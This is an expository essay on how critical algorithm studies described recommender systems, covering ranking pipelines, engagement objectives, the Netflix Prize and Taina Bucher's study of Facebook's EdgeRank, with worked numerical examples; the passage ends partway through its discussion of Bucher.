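# How critical algorithm studies described recommender systems: ranking, classification and traps

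## How recommenders order items, and where a learned objective enters

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger pool. The items may be films, songs or products; on social media they are mostly other people's posts. According to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies made recommenders a key part of their products only in the 2010s.

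In the same years, scholars outside computer science began to write about such software. Critical algorithm studies is research on the social and political role of algorithms, mostly in media studies, sociology and anthropology. Tarleton Gillespie and Nick Seaver compiled a reading list for the field, which the Social Media Collective (2015), a research group at Microsoft, announced with 132 entries. In the December 2016 version, *Critical Algorithm Studies*, they explained that they had included little by computer scientists because they wanted to catalogue the interest in algorithms beyond mathematics and computing. Three texts from this field are central here: Taina Bucher's "Want to Be on the Top?" (2012), on the EdgeRank formula with which Facebook ordered its News Feed; Gillespie's "The Relevance of Algorithms" (2014, in draft from 2012); and Seaver's "Captivating Algorithms" (2019),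 which treats recommenders as traps. The question is whether Bucher, Gillespie and Seaver registered systems that learn to raise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments, viewing time and return visits, or mainly described sorting by criteria that designers chose. Answering it requires knowing the different ways a recommender can order a list.

### From a pool of items to a list

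Ranking means putting items in order by a score, whatever the source of the score. Classification means assigning people or items to categories, which a person may write by hand or a program may learn from data. Curation means selecting items by criteria that people have chosen, whether an editor or software applies them. A single feed can use all three at different stages.

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed the usual sequence of stages from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation comes first, before any ranking. Automated filters classify posts and either remove those in forbidden categories or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower.

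What remains is still too much to examine closely, so a fast, rough procedure called candidate generation cuts it to perhaps 500 items. Where users follow one another, the candidates can be whatever the followed accounts have posted since the user's last visit, plus some good items the user missed. Where following matters less, engineers often choose candidates with a smaller version of the later ranking model that needs less compute. Google's course for developers gives the example of YouTube, where the candidate generator reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Many feeds combine both sources. The public code in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), for instance, draws on posts from accounts the user follows and on posts that a learned retrieval model finds elsewhere.

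The ranking stage then scores each candidate on the value of showing it to this user now and sorts them from highest to lowest. A last stage, re-ranking, corrects the list as a whole. Because the ranking stage scores each item separately, it cannot prevent a tedious feed in which the top ten posts are all about one quarrel. Thorburn and colleagues report that Instagram's Explore view penalises successive posts from one author, and that YouTube has experimented with capping the number of similar videos in any stretch of the list. Even these corrections may serve engagement in the long run. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Better Feeds*, a report by academic and industry specialists, that less variety may increase engagement today but spoil the experience over months.

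Most of the argument about recommenders concerns the number the ranking stage produces. A company may want advertising revenue, or contented users who come back for years. Narayanan points out that such goals are little help in choosing one item for one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to measure how that choice affects those goals. Engagement can be measured within seconds, because the software records what the user did with each post it showed. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy for goals they cannot observe as directly.

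### Four ways an objective can enter

An objective is the quantity that engineers train or adjust a system to increase. It can enter a feed in at least four ways, all of which can be illustrated with one invented example. A user opens an app, which has to choose between two posts for the top of her feed. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph. If the app shows it to her, she has a 0.20 chance of liking it and a 0.01 chance of commenting. Post B is a neighbour's complaint about parking. If the app shows her that instead, the chances are 0.05 for a like and 0.06 for a comment.

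The oldest method is a hand-written formula. The simplest one, newest first, ordered the first generation of social media feeds, according to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms*. If the neighbour posted at ten and the friend at nine, B goes on top, whatever the four probabilities are. A more elaborate formula might add points for photographs and for close friends and subtract them for age. EdgeRank was a formula of this general type. Facebook's engineers based it on their own estimates of which kinds of post people would find engaging and, on Narayanan's account, used no machine learning. So engineers can write a formula with engagement as their goal, but if their estimates turn out wrong, the formula stays the same until somebody notices and rewrites it.

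Most large feeds now combine learned predictions with weights. A model estimates the probability of each kind of response, and a second formula, which engineers call the value model, adds the estimates up:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like or a comment, and each w is the weight that action carries. The probabilities come from models that engineers fit to records of past behaviour. Narayanan reduces the logic of that fitting to the question of how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this post. People often set the weights. If the company gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5, A scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25 and B scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.35, so B, the parking complaint, ranks first. If both weights are 1, A ranks first by 0.21 to 0.11. With the like weight still at 1, the posts tie at 0.23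 when a comment has a weight of 3, and B ranks first at any higher comment weight. The company can therefore change the top of her feed by changing a weight, even if the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

This arrangement has two objectives. Engineers train the models to predict accurately, and the ranking stage then orders items by a weighted sum of the predictions. Even perfectly accurate models could therefore produce very different feeds, depending on the weights. The sum also includes more than engagement. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on authenticity and recommendation, reproduces a simplified value model from Thorburn and colleagues in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, while the probability that a post is clickbait counts minus 10 and the probability that it is low-quality news minus 7. Those negative terms are learned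 classifications, weighted by a human judgement of their importance.

Moehring and colleagues describe a variant in which the human judgement is harder to see. Engineers first write rules that assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, such as a follow or a like. They then train a neural network, a model with many adjustable parameters, to predict the combined value directly. The finished network contains no explicit rule that a comment is worth five likes, for example, although a person made that kind of decision before training began.

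An A/B test brings in an objective from outside the formula. The company shows two versions of its system to random groups of users and keeps the version that scores better on a chosen measure. Because users are assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the versions. Suppose that showing post A gives a 0.60 chance that the user returns tomorrow, and showing post B gives a 0.50 chance. One group gets the feed with weights of 1 and 5, which puts B on top, and the other gets equal weights, which puts A on top. If the company judges by returns, it keeps the equal weights because more users in that group came back, whether or not anyone at the company believes a like is worth as much as a comment.

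Companies measure different things in such tests. *Recommender Systems*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists sales, conversion rates, activity on the platform, returning customers and renewed subscriptions, and contrasts these with the academic literature's usual concern for how useful the recommendations are to the people who get them. Some firms automate the choice of weights. Thorburn and colleagues cite Google and LinkedIn, where an algorithm sets the weights to raise one overriding measure, such as retention. The phrase "hand-set weights" is also imprecise for formulas that engineers typed in by hand, because after a few hundred tests, users' behavior may have determined most of the numbers. The length of a test matters too, since a two-week test selects for effects that appear within two weeks. Moehring and colleagues say that firms reward product teams for short-term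 gains in usage, and they propose that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least a year and compare them with everyone else.

Reinforcement learning makes later reward the thing that the system learns from. A policy is a rule that maps a situation (what the system has recorded about the user, the time, the available posts) to an action (which post to show). In reinforcement learning engineers train the policy by the rewards that follow its actions, often over many steps. The usual quantity to raise is the expected value of the discounted sum of rewards:

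G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step after the action, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on, and G is the total. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that engineers choose to set how much later rewards count. "Expected" means the average over all possible outcomes, since nobody can be sure what the user will do. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, a reward eight days from now counts a little under half as much as the same reward tomorrow.

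Suppose the reward is 1 on any day the user comes back and 0 on any other day. Post A contributes 0.60 to the first term and post B contributes 0.50. If the posts make no difference to later days, a policy trained on this reward will show A, regardless of how anyone would have weighted likes and comments, because the reward does not include them. If B brought the user back more often later in the month, a γ close to 1 could reverse the choice. Training does not require an explanation of why A has this effect, but it does require trials, including some of posts the system does not yet rate highly, because otherwise it would have no record of what those posts lead to.

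Detecting an effect on return rates is harder than the example suggests. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, a company would need about 400 users in each group to detect a difference between return rates of 0.50 and 0.60. One post in a real feed changes the chance of a return by far less, and detecting a difference between 0.500 and 0.501 takes about four million users in each group. This difficulty is why Narayanan's remark about small decisions and distant goals matters, and it is a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that any given feed optimizes for long-run reward.

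| How the order is fixed | Post A | Post B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9 o'clock | 10 o'clock | B |
| Predictions, weights 1 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | B |
| Predictions, equal weights | 0.21 | 0.11 | A |
| Policy rewarded for a return tomorrow | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |

In every row the user sees an ordered list. From that list she could not tell the newest-first feed from the one that favours comments, or the equal-weights feed from the trained policy. Neither could a scholar who studied the app by using it, at least until she had seen a great many lists. Large platforms also combine the methods, so a feed may contain hand-written penalties and learned probabilities, with weights tuned through years of A/B tests. Because one system can contain both a designer's criteria and a learned objective, one has to ask where in the system each sits rather than sort whole systems into one type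 or the other.

### Four questions to put to an account

Each scholarly account will be assessed on the same four questions, about target, learning, feedback and authorship. A critic can do well on one and poorly on another.

The question of target is whether an author names the quantity being raised. An author who writes that Facebook raises the number of comments, minutes of viewing, or the share of users who return the next day has named a target, whereas "relevant" and "popular" name only a virtue or an impression. The choice of target can change the order of posts. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) shows this with a handful of political posts, which appear in a different order when ranked by approval from both political sides than when ranked by engagement from like-minded users.

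An author describes learning only if they say that the rule is fitted to behaviour. Naming a target is not enough, because a critic might correctly write that a company wants people to stay longer and still imagine engineers writing out by hand what keeps them there. Narayanan thinks this picture is common and wrong for current systems. He grants that platforms employ psychologists, but says that very little human insight into what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking, which mostly extracts patterns from records of behaviour.

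Feedback here means a loop through the data, in which the system's output changes what users and creators do, their changed behaviour is recorded, and engineers fit the next version of the system to that record. An author answers the question about feedback fully only if she says that the behaviour goes back into the system. Saying that people adapt is not enough, because they adapt to any rule. Brookings notes that under newest-first ordering, people who want a wide audience post constantly to stay near the top, although that ordering involves no learning. When creators urge followers to like a post or send a message because they believe the algorithm rewards it, they change the meaning of the signals that train it. Less visibly, last month's lists also determine what the system can learn from this month, because a user cannot like a post she never saw.

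The question of authorship is whether the author allows for results that no designer chose. Specialists disagree about how to describe such results. Moehring and colleagues discuss a finding by Facebook that posts close to breaking its rules attract more engagement. They deny that this is natural, and call the prominence of such posts a design choice. Narayanan, a member of the same working group, had written two years earlier that engineers have very little control over the effects of recommendation algorithms. Distinguishing the target from the result resolves part of the disagreement. In the example, the company chose to reward returns and is responsible for that choice. It did not choose to favor holiday photographs over parking complaints, and its engineers might be surprised to learn that the system did so. But they could find out, and if they then left the system unchanged, favoring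 the photographs would be closer to a choice.

A "no" to any of these questions is not by itself a fault. An account of a formula with hand-set numbers, for example, is correct to leave out learning. Each account needs two sets of answers, one for the system it was written about and one for the systems that came afterwards.

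## 2000 to 2011: Critics of search rankings, and the Netflix Prize

Introna and Nissenbaum were among the first scholars to treat an ordered list on a screen as a political matter. In *Shaping the web* (2000), published six years before Facebook had a News Feed, they argued that search engines systematically give prominence to some sites and leave others out, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. Few people will ever find a site on the fortieth page of results, and Introna and Nissenbaum feared that such biases would narrow what the Web could do for society.

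In *The Politics of Search*, a retrospective on Introna and Nissenbaum's article, Granka (2010) writes that they doubted searchers had the choice and competition that a working market needs, and predicted that a market would pander to mass tastes. Both points count against relying on dissatisfied users to switch engines. Introna and Nissenbaum asked for public oversight, and for companies to disclose exactly how they index and rank pages, so that searchers could see the bias in their results and site owners could see why they ranked where they did. The disclosure proposal assumes that engineers have written down a rule that stays the same long enough to be worth publishing.

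In 2000, critics had good reason to ask about the criteria that search engine designers chose. PageRank, the method behind Google's early results, counts a link to a page as a vote for it and gives more weight to votes from pages that attract many links. A bakery with one link from a national newspaper can therefore outrank a rival with a dozen links from obscure personal pages. The order depends on links made by millions of people, but engineers decided that those links should count as votes.

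By 2010 the ranking rule was harder to specify. Granka, who was at Stanford and also worked in user research at Google, says web rankings draw on words, links and user behaviour. Search engines record which results people click, how long they read a page and how they reword a query that failed. If searchers click the third result more often than the two above it, some algorithms can learn to move it up. Her article is good evidence that anyone who read the technical literature in 2010 could have known about rankings that learn from behaviour, but because she relies mostly on published research here and words the point cautiously, it is weak evidence of how much clicks counted in Google's live ranking.

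Granka rejects full disclosure. She writes that the general principles of ranking are already public, and that publishing the exact weights would mostly help spammers. She adds that it would let competitors copy a single formula, so that a site ranked low on one engine would rank low on all of them. Her employer had an interest in that conclusion, but the spam argument is still sound, because people had already pushed pages up Google's rankings with only a general knowledge of how it worked. The copying argument is weaker, since it assumes that rivals would adopt a formula just because they could read it. Click data also limit the value of disclosure, because a site owner might learn from a published formula that clicks count, but could not learn from it what order next month's clicks will produce.

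*Does Google shape what we know?*, a later reply to Introna and Nissenbaum, gives users most of the credit for search results, arguing that Google only channels their attention. But the company still decides which user behaviour counts in a page's favour. Engineers who treat a long visit as a sign that a page was useful are making a judgement, since a reader might have stayed because the page was confusing. A search engine that uses reading time this way treats it as evidence of quality and isn't trying to increase it, though another system could use the same record with that goal.

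Judged by the four questions, Introna and Nissenbaum's central claim has two weaknesses. It is about prominence, which is not a quantity that a system could be trained to raise, and it does not depend on learning. Both weaknesses are minor in an article from 2000. On authorship, they were ahead of many later critics because they accepted from the start that a search engine could exclude sites without anyone intending it.

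### Categories, written and inferred

The other half of the vocabulary came from the sociology of classification. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied systems such as the international list of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. A South African official who classified someone as "Coloured" rather than "White" also determined where that person could live. Bowker and Star concluded that categories are political, because people choose them, decide what belongs in each, and live with the results. Gillespie's *The Relevance of Algorithms* later applied their argument to the databases that algorithms work on.

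An item's category can also determine its rank. *Algorithmic Culture* (Striphas, 2015) begins with the Easter weekend of 2009, when messages about Amazon rose to the top of Twitter's trending topics. Amazon had mistakenly filed thousands of gay-friendly books as "adult", a category its sales ranking excluded. The ranking formula worked as intended, and the damage came from a label someone had applied before it ran.

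In both cases the categories were in place before the people or the books arrived, and someone could have printed them in a manual. The sociologist David Beer was interested in software that works less visibly. His example in "Power through the algorithm?" (2009), a title phrase he borrowed from the sociologist Scott Lash, was Last.fm, a music service that recorded what its members played and suggested more. Gillespie cites Beer for the observation that companies anticipate a user partly from what they know about people statistically and demographically like her. A listener's suggestions therefore depend on her own records and on those of strangers, which she cannot see.

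Engineers had been building such systems for fifteen years by then. Tapestry, an early email filter from the Xerox PARC laboratory, let readers rate messages but relied on rules that users wrote themselves. *Recommender Systems* recounts that in 1994 GroupLens predicted automatically what a person would like. Its nearest-neighbour method found the people whose past ratings most resembled that person's and used their opinions of items the person had not yet rated. No one had to define these people as a group or name it. Beer's description of power fitted software that already learned from behaviour, although "algorithm" in his title also covers hand-written rules.

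*A New Algorithmic Identity* (Cheney-Lippold, 2011) is mainly about how marketing and web-analytics companies infer categories of identity, such as gender, largely from the sites people visit. Cheney-Lippold called this "soft biopolitics". Biopolitics is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for governing people as a population, through matters such as health and birth rates. In the soft version, code and statistics construct the categories from browsing records, and the categories then regulate what a person sees online.

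An invented case shows how such a category can shift. A marketing firm has a panel of volunteers who have stated their sex, and 70 per cent of the panel members who read a certain recipe site are women. The firm therefore gives any unknown reader of the site a 0.7 probability of being a woman and, because that is above one half, classifies the reader as "woman". A year later, many more men on the panel read the site, and the share of women has fallen to 40 per cent. The firm recalculates and classifies the same reader as "man", although the reader's browsing has not changed. The evidence that places someone in the category "woman" has changed, though its name has not, and no employee needs to have decided on the change.

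Cheney-Lippold returned to the subject in his book *We Are Data* (2017), which describes algorithms that assign and reassign people's gender, race and citizenship. Classification in this literature therefore did not always mean fixed or hand-written categories, including in later complaints about "sorting". Inference from data did not free people from the older categories either. The Society Pages, a sociology website, contrasts Cheney-Lippold's inferred identities with those that people read from one another's bodies, and warns that the two often work together.

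His account deals with learning better than most accounts of its time, but it doesn't show that the firms' target was to hold people's attention. The firms he describes want to know who someone is so that they can market to her, which they can do without trying to keep her on a page longer.

### A million dollars for a better guess

In the late 2000s thousands of programmers were fitting categories that, unlike Cheney-Lippold's, had no ordinary names. At the time, Netflix rented out DVDs by post, and its Cinematch program used customers' ratings of one to five stars to suggest more films. *Theses on Netflix* (2008), an essay on the writer Tom Slee's website, repeats the company's claim that Cinematch drove 60 per cent of rentals, and values those rentals at more than half a billion dollars in 2008. Written while the Netflix Prize was still running, it also predicts that recommenders will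 help to shape the creative parts of society.

Netflix's own researchers could not test every published method on a dataset as large as the company's. On 2 October 2006, Netflix released a large set of its data and offered one million dollars to whoever could model it to a set level of accuracy, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). More than 5,000 teams registered.

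The task was to fill in a grid with a row for each customer and a column for each film, where a cell holds the number of stars the customer gave the film. *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) illustrates the problem with four users and five items, where 13 of the 20 cells contain ratings. Netflix's grid was far emptier, with about 480,000 rows, 17,770 columns and 100 million ratings, which filled just over 1% of the cells. To test a method, an organizer hides some of the known ratings, has the program predict them and compares the predictions with the actual ratings.

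The measure of success was root mean square error, or RMSE. If e₁ is the first prediction minus the actual rating, e₂ the same difference for the second rating, and so on up to n ratings, then

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

Suppose a program predicts 4.2, 3 and 5 stars for three films, and the customer's actual ratings are 5, 3 and 4. The errors are −0.8, 0 and 1. Their squares are 0.64, 0 and 1, which add up to 1.64. Dividing by 3 gives about 0.547, and the square root of that is about 0.74. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, and it gives large errors extra weight, so missing by two stars adds four times as much to the total as missing by one.

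To win, a team had to bring RMSE 10 per cent below Cinematch's figure, from about 0.95 stars to about 0.86. A program can meet that target without changing what it recommends. In the small example, predicting 4.83 instead of 5 for the third film would cut the RMSE by 10 per cent, to about 0.67. The third film would still be at the top of the customer's list, followed by the first and then the second, even though she liked the first film best.

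### How matrix factorization learns

Matrix factorization was among the most successful methods in the contest. It gives every customer a short list of numbers and every film a list of the same length, and it predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together, position by position, and adding up the products:

predicted rating = b + u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + uₖfₖ

Here b is a starting value, such as the average rating adjusted for how generously the customer rates and how well people in general like the film. The u's describe the customer and the f's describe the film. The engineer chooses k, the number of positions. The u's and f's are called hidden or "latent" factors because they aren't in the data and the program has to find them.

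The program starts from arbitrary values and corrects them one rating at a time. Suppose k is 2, the starting value b is 3.5, the customer's numbers are 0.8 and 0.4, and the film's numbers are 1.0 and −0.25. The prediction is 3.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.25) = 4.2. The customer gave the film 5 stars, so the prediction was 0.8 too low. The program shifts each of her numbers by a small fraction of the error, say a tenth, multiplied by the film's number in the same position. It shifts the film's numbers in the same way, using her original numbers. Her numbers become 0.88 and 0.38, the film's become 1.064 and −0.218, and the prediction rises to about 4.35. The program moves on to the next rating and goes through the whole set many times.

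The shifts also affect predictions for everyone else. The film's new numbers alter what the program predicts for other people who might watch it, and the customer's new numbers alter its predictions for films she has never rated. In this way it can fill the empty cells. Someone with only a few ratings poses a problem, because the program could fit those few perfectly with extreme numbers that predict badly elsewhere. Engineers therefore add a penalty for large numbers, so that training minimizes

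sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of all the squared u's and f's)

The engineer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how strongly the penalty pulls the numbers towards zero. People choose the error measure, the number of factors and the penalty, but not what each factor means.

Sometimes nobody can tell what a factor represents. Mind Hacks' *seeing the mind amidst the numbers* (2009) quotes a press report on singular value decomposition, the contestants' usual name for this family of methods. One factor had grouped the film "It Had to Be You" with a version of "Bleak House", and the reporter could find no connection between them. Martin Chabbert, a contestant, assured him that the method scored 4 per cent better than Cinematch. Chris Volinsky, another contestant, thought such methods picked up things "that we would never, ever think of ourselves." Mind Hacks is more sceptical. A factor like this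 might capture a shared nostalgia, or it might just mean that each film is under 90 minutes long. The accuracy score shows only that the grouping helps to predict ratings, not which explanation is right.

Bowker and Star could ask who had drawn up a category, and the marketing firm in the invented case at least started from the word "woman". With a latent factor, a critic can still ask who chose to predict star ratings and who recorded those ratings, but there may be no answer to the question of who decided that two films belong together.

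The final gains that won the prize came from ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models. If a customer gives a film 4 stars and two models predict 4.6 and 3.6, their errors are 0.6 and −0.4, but the average of their predictions, 4.1, is off by only 0.1. Combining helps most when the models make different mistakes, so rival teams had a reason to merge. In 2009, Netflix awarded the prize to a team formed by three earlier teams.

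### Why Netflix did not deploy the winner

Netflix never deployed the winning ensemble. The last small gain in accuracy had required the largest number of models, and in 2012 the company's engineers explained that it did not seem worth the work of running so complicated a system on the live site. The contest was still useful to Netflix, which had already adopted two methods from an earlier stage, one of them matrix factorization.

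Netflix's move to streaming had also shifted the focus of its recommendations, as the company explains in a passage quoted by *Movie recommendations and the time-shifted self*, a post on the blog kottke.org. A DVD customer chose a film to watch several days later and might rate it afterwards. A streaming customer chooses something to watch now, can give up after ten minutes and try something else, and leaves a record of all this without rating anything. Predicted stars were therefore no longer Netflix's only evidence of what people liked, and perhaps not the best.

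A lower RMSE also did not necessarily mean a better recommender, whatever the business. *Recommender Systems* points out that RMSE gives equal weight to errors on every film, although a customer never sees most of the films for which the program predicts a low rating. Whether such a film deserves one star or two makes no difference to her list. The hidden ratings are also an unusual sample, because people tend to choose films they expect to like and are more likely to rate a film they loved or hated than one they found tolerable. A model that predicts those ratings well may do badly on films the customer would never have picked.

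Jannach and Bauer cite several studies, one of them about Netflix, in which results on stored data did not indicate how well an algorithm worked in practice. Academic researchers still largely used stored data. Of 117 recommender papers from two large artificial intelligence conferences in 2018 and 2019, more than 92 per cent used nothing else.

### The contest as an argument about culture

The best-known critical study of the contest is Hallinan and Striphas's *Recommended for you* (2016), which examines how algorithmic information processing affects the meaning of the word "culture" and, with it, what people do. They argue that the contest, which Netflix presented as a technical challenge for engineers, was equally an effort to reinterpret culture. They compare the contest's version of culture with three senses of the word that the critic Raymond Williams had distinguished: the cultivation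 of the mind, the way of life of a people, and works of art. They find that it overlapped with these senses but also departed from them in important ways.

The grid gives their argument some support. A program that factorizes it represents a film only as a column of people's ratings, so the film's script, director and genre matter only if they affect those ratings. But contestants could predict judgements about films without claiming to know what films are for, and most of them probably thought of their work that way. Since Netflix never used the winning ensemble, any effect of the contest on culture must have come from the methods Netflix did adopt and from the ideas about taste that the contest spread.

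Hallinan and Striphas answer the question about target best of the four, stating it exactly as a 10 per cent gain in the accuracy of the existing system. Their case involved learning, because the leading entries were models fitted to ratings. But their general term, "algorithmic information processing", does not depend on learning, and much of their argument about culture would also apply to a company that ranked films by a hand-written formula.

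The contest itself gave little evidence about feedback, because Netflix gave every team the same fixed records and no entry changed what a customer watched next. A feedback loop could arise only when Netflix used a method on its site and collected the ratings that followed. Hallinan and Striphas's interest in cultural practice points towards only the first half of such a loop. On authorship, they describe the contest as an effort to reinterpret culture, which draws attention to the people and the company behind it, so the pairing of "It Had to Be You" with "Bleak House" is a better example of a result that no one chose.

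Their argument about culture fits later systems better than their description of what the systems were built to optimise. A company that orders films by what people watch is still using data in place of a critic's judgement. But recommender developers moved from measuring accuracy towards measuring how well a system retains its users. Seaver traces this change in *Captivating algorithms*.

Suppose one program predicts that a customer would give a documentary about a famine 4.6 stars and a light comedy 3.4. Another program, trained on viewing records, predicts a 0.10 chance that she will start the documentary tonight and a 0.40 chance that she will start the comedy. The first program ranks the documentary higher, while the second ranks the comedy higher. Both have learned from data and both may be accurate, but only the second ranks by likely engagement. A critic who knew only that a service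 used machine learning could not tell which kind of program it was using. EdgeRank was written by hand rather than learned from data, but it was designed for engagement.

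## 2011 to 2012: Bucher on Facebook's EdgeRank

Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, and at first its staff adjusted the order of stories by hand. MarTech's 2013 article *EdgeRank Is Dead* repeats a recollection by Chris Cox, a Facebook vice president, that he and a co-worker turned "knobs" to move photographs up a little and platform stories down a little in response to users' emails, many of them angry. EdgeRank came later, once businesses and clubs were posting to the feed as well as friends.

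In *Want to be on the top?*, Bucher (2012) examined Facebook's feed as it worked between April and August 2011. She was then completing a doctorate at the University of Oslo. About 750 million people used Facebook, but as far as she knew, nobody had yet published a critical analysis of EdgeRank.

At the time, the feed had two versions. Top News, the default, showed what Facebook's help pages described as the most interesting content from a user's friends. Most Recent was supposed to show everything as it happened. In February 2011, Facebook changed the default setting of Most Recent, without telling anyone, so that it showed only the friends and Pages a user interacted with most. Users who noticed asked where their friends had gone. Bucher infers from the protest that users' idea of what they ought to see differed from Facebook's.

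### The formula, with one worked post

Facebook called each item in the feed an object and each interaction with it an edge. Posting a photograph creates its first edge, according to The Next Web's *Everything you need to know about Facebook’s EdgeRank* (2011), and every later like, comment or tag adds another. EdgeRank multiplied three numbers for each edge. Affinity measures how much the viewer interacts with another user, for instance by sending private messages or looking at that person's profile. Weight depends on the kind of edge, and a comment probably had more than a like because it takes more effort. Time decay shrinks the value of an edge as it ages. The score of the whole post is the sum over its edges:

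score = a₁w₁d₁ + a₂w₂d₂ + a₃w₃d₃ + …

Here a is affinity, w is weight and d is time decay. Suppose Ingrid opens Facebook one evening. Tom, whom she knows slightly, posted a photograph of his boat that morning. Her close friend Ruth commented on it an hour ago, and Paul, whom she barely knows, has just liked it. The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody outside Facebook knew the real ones.

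| Edge | Affinity | Weight | Time decay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom posts the photograph | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Ruth comments | 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| Paul likes it | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The photograph scores 2.00, and nine-tenths of that comes from Ruth's comment. If Ruth had also posted a status update an hour ago and nobody had responded, the update would score 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45, so Ingrid would see the photograph of Tom's boat above her close friend's update. With no comments or likes, the photograph would have scored 0.50 when Tom posted it and 0.10 by the evening.

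Bucher defines affinity inconsistently. In one place she says it is the relationship between the viewer and the person who created the item, and in another she says it builds up towards the person who created the edge. The table follows the second definition, as does *EdgeRank, the Facebook Newsfeed Algorithm* (2010), a post on a personal blog. The post concludes that if a user's friends from school are the first to comment on something the user posts, other school friends are likely to see it, while friends from graduate school may not.

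The definition of affinity determines how much other people's interactions with a post raise its score for a given viewer. If affinity means closeness to Tom alone, his photograph scores 0.5 × (0.2 + 2.0 + 1.0) = 1.6 for Ingrid and for anyone else who knows him equally well. If it means closeness to each person who interacted with the photograph, the score is only 0.2 for a viewer who is identical to Ingrid except that she has never interacted with Ruth.

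Bucher took the formula from an April 2010 article by Kincaid on the technology site TechCrunch. According to The Next Web, the public learned of EdgeRank from two Facebook engineers who explained the method at about that time. She therefore knew the outline that Facebook had chosen to disclose a year before she tested the feed, but none of the weights. She says that the ranking must have used other factors too, and that the greater value of comments is an assumption. The Next Web goes further and ranks photographs and videos above links, and links above status updates, but admits that no clear data support this order.

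### Two months of screenshots

In March and April 2011 Bucher used her own Facebook profile to find out how much of what her friends posted reached Top News. A couple of times a week she took screenshots of the whole Top News feed, found its oldest story, and counted the stories in Most Recent going back to the same time. On a randomly selected day in April, Top News had 45 stories and Most Recent had 280, so 16 per cent of the stories reached Top News.

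That figure is too high, because some of the 45 stories had never been in the other feed. Facebook created these "communication stories", as Bucher calls them, for Top News from interactions between two friends, in the form "X commented on Y's photo". They made up a third of her Top News on average, and between 24 and 40 per cent on particular days, so she lowered her estimate to 12 per cent.

Bucher's own numbers give a figure slightly lower than 12 per cent. Subtracting a third of the 45 stories leaves 30 out of 280, or 10.7 per cent. Only the bottom of her range, 24 per cent, gives 12 per cent, while the top gives 9.6. The error is small, and the lower figure would have better supported her argument that few stories got through.

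A story less than three hours old had a 40 to 50 per cent chance of appearing in Top News. If, say, 40 of the 280 stories were that recent and 18 of them appeared, then only 12 of the other 240 did, or 5 per cent. Much of the scarcity that Bucher measured could therefore come from time decay. She still concludes that constant interaction improves a story's chances more than recent posting does, but she has no comparable rate for stories with many comments.

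Bucher's evidence about interaction comes mainly from another sample, of 42 posts in Top News. Only three were friends' stories that nobody had liked or commented on. Fifteen were status updates with responses, ten were communication stories, and eleven came from Pages she had liked. She doesn't account for the other three. None of the Page stories had more than one like, so together with the three friends' stories, a third of the sample had reached Top News with almost no interaction.

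The ten communication stories are also poor evidence that the ranking favoured posts with responses, because Facebook could compose such a story only after somebody had responded. Excluding them leaves 18 ordinary posts by friends, three of which had no response. Bucher doesn't report how many posts in Most Recent had none, so it is unclear whether three is unusually few. If one in six of her friends' posts usually went without a like or comment, a random selection of 18 would on average include three such posts.

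Bucher worked from a single profile, which can't settle much. She acknowledges this and asks for studies that use many. Top News changed with how often she visited Facebook, and she could not measure that effect. She also does not say which setting of Most Recent she used. If it was the new default, the 280 stories were already a selection and the true share was even lower. She could not have known that Facebook, by MarTech's dating, had begun to replace EdgeRank with machine learning around the start of 2011, so her screenshots may show the newer system.

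Weber (2010) had already provided better evidence that interaction leads to visibility. In *Facebook News Feed Settings*, Weber spent a month testing the feed with volunteers. *How Facebook decides what to show you*, a post on kottke.org, quotes what happened to "Phil", a newcomer who posted several times a day. Most of his friends saw none of his updates during his first week, and this changed only when the volunteers began interacting with him, as instructed. The test involved only one newcomer and a small group of friends, but the testers changed how much those friends interacted with him and saw his visibility increase, an effect that screenshots of an ordinary feed cannot show. Weber called this a Catch-22, since a user needs interaction to get exposure and exposure to get interaction.

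### The Panopticon reversed

Bucher's larger argument starts from the Panopticon, a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham in which the cells form a ring around a central tower. A prisoner can never tell whether a guard in the tower is watching. In *Discipline and Punish*, Michel Foucault used the building as a model of how power can work without force. Because the prisoner might be watched at any moment, he polices himself as if he always were. Foucault called this kind of power discipline. Later writers on digital surveillance often borrowed the model to describe a user whom companies and states can always see.

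Bucher takes from Foucault the idea that a technical arrangement decides who can be seen, and by whom. She argues that Facebook reverses the Panopticon, which exposes every prisoner equally, because Top News shows some people's posts and leaves out most. Since visibility is scarce, users face "the threat of invisibility", the possibility that friends will stop seeing them because the ranking does not count them as important enough. Posts that draw likes and comments get shown, so visibility rewards participation. People who want to be seen change their behaviour until they resemble the user Facebook finds useful, one who posts, comments and responds.

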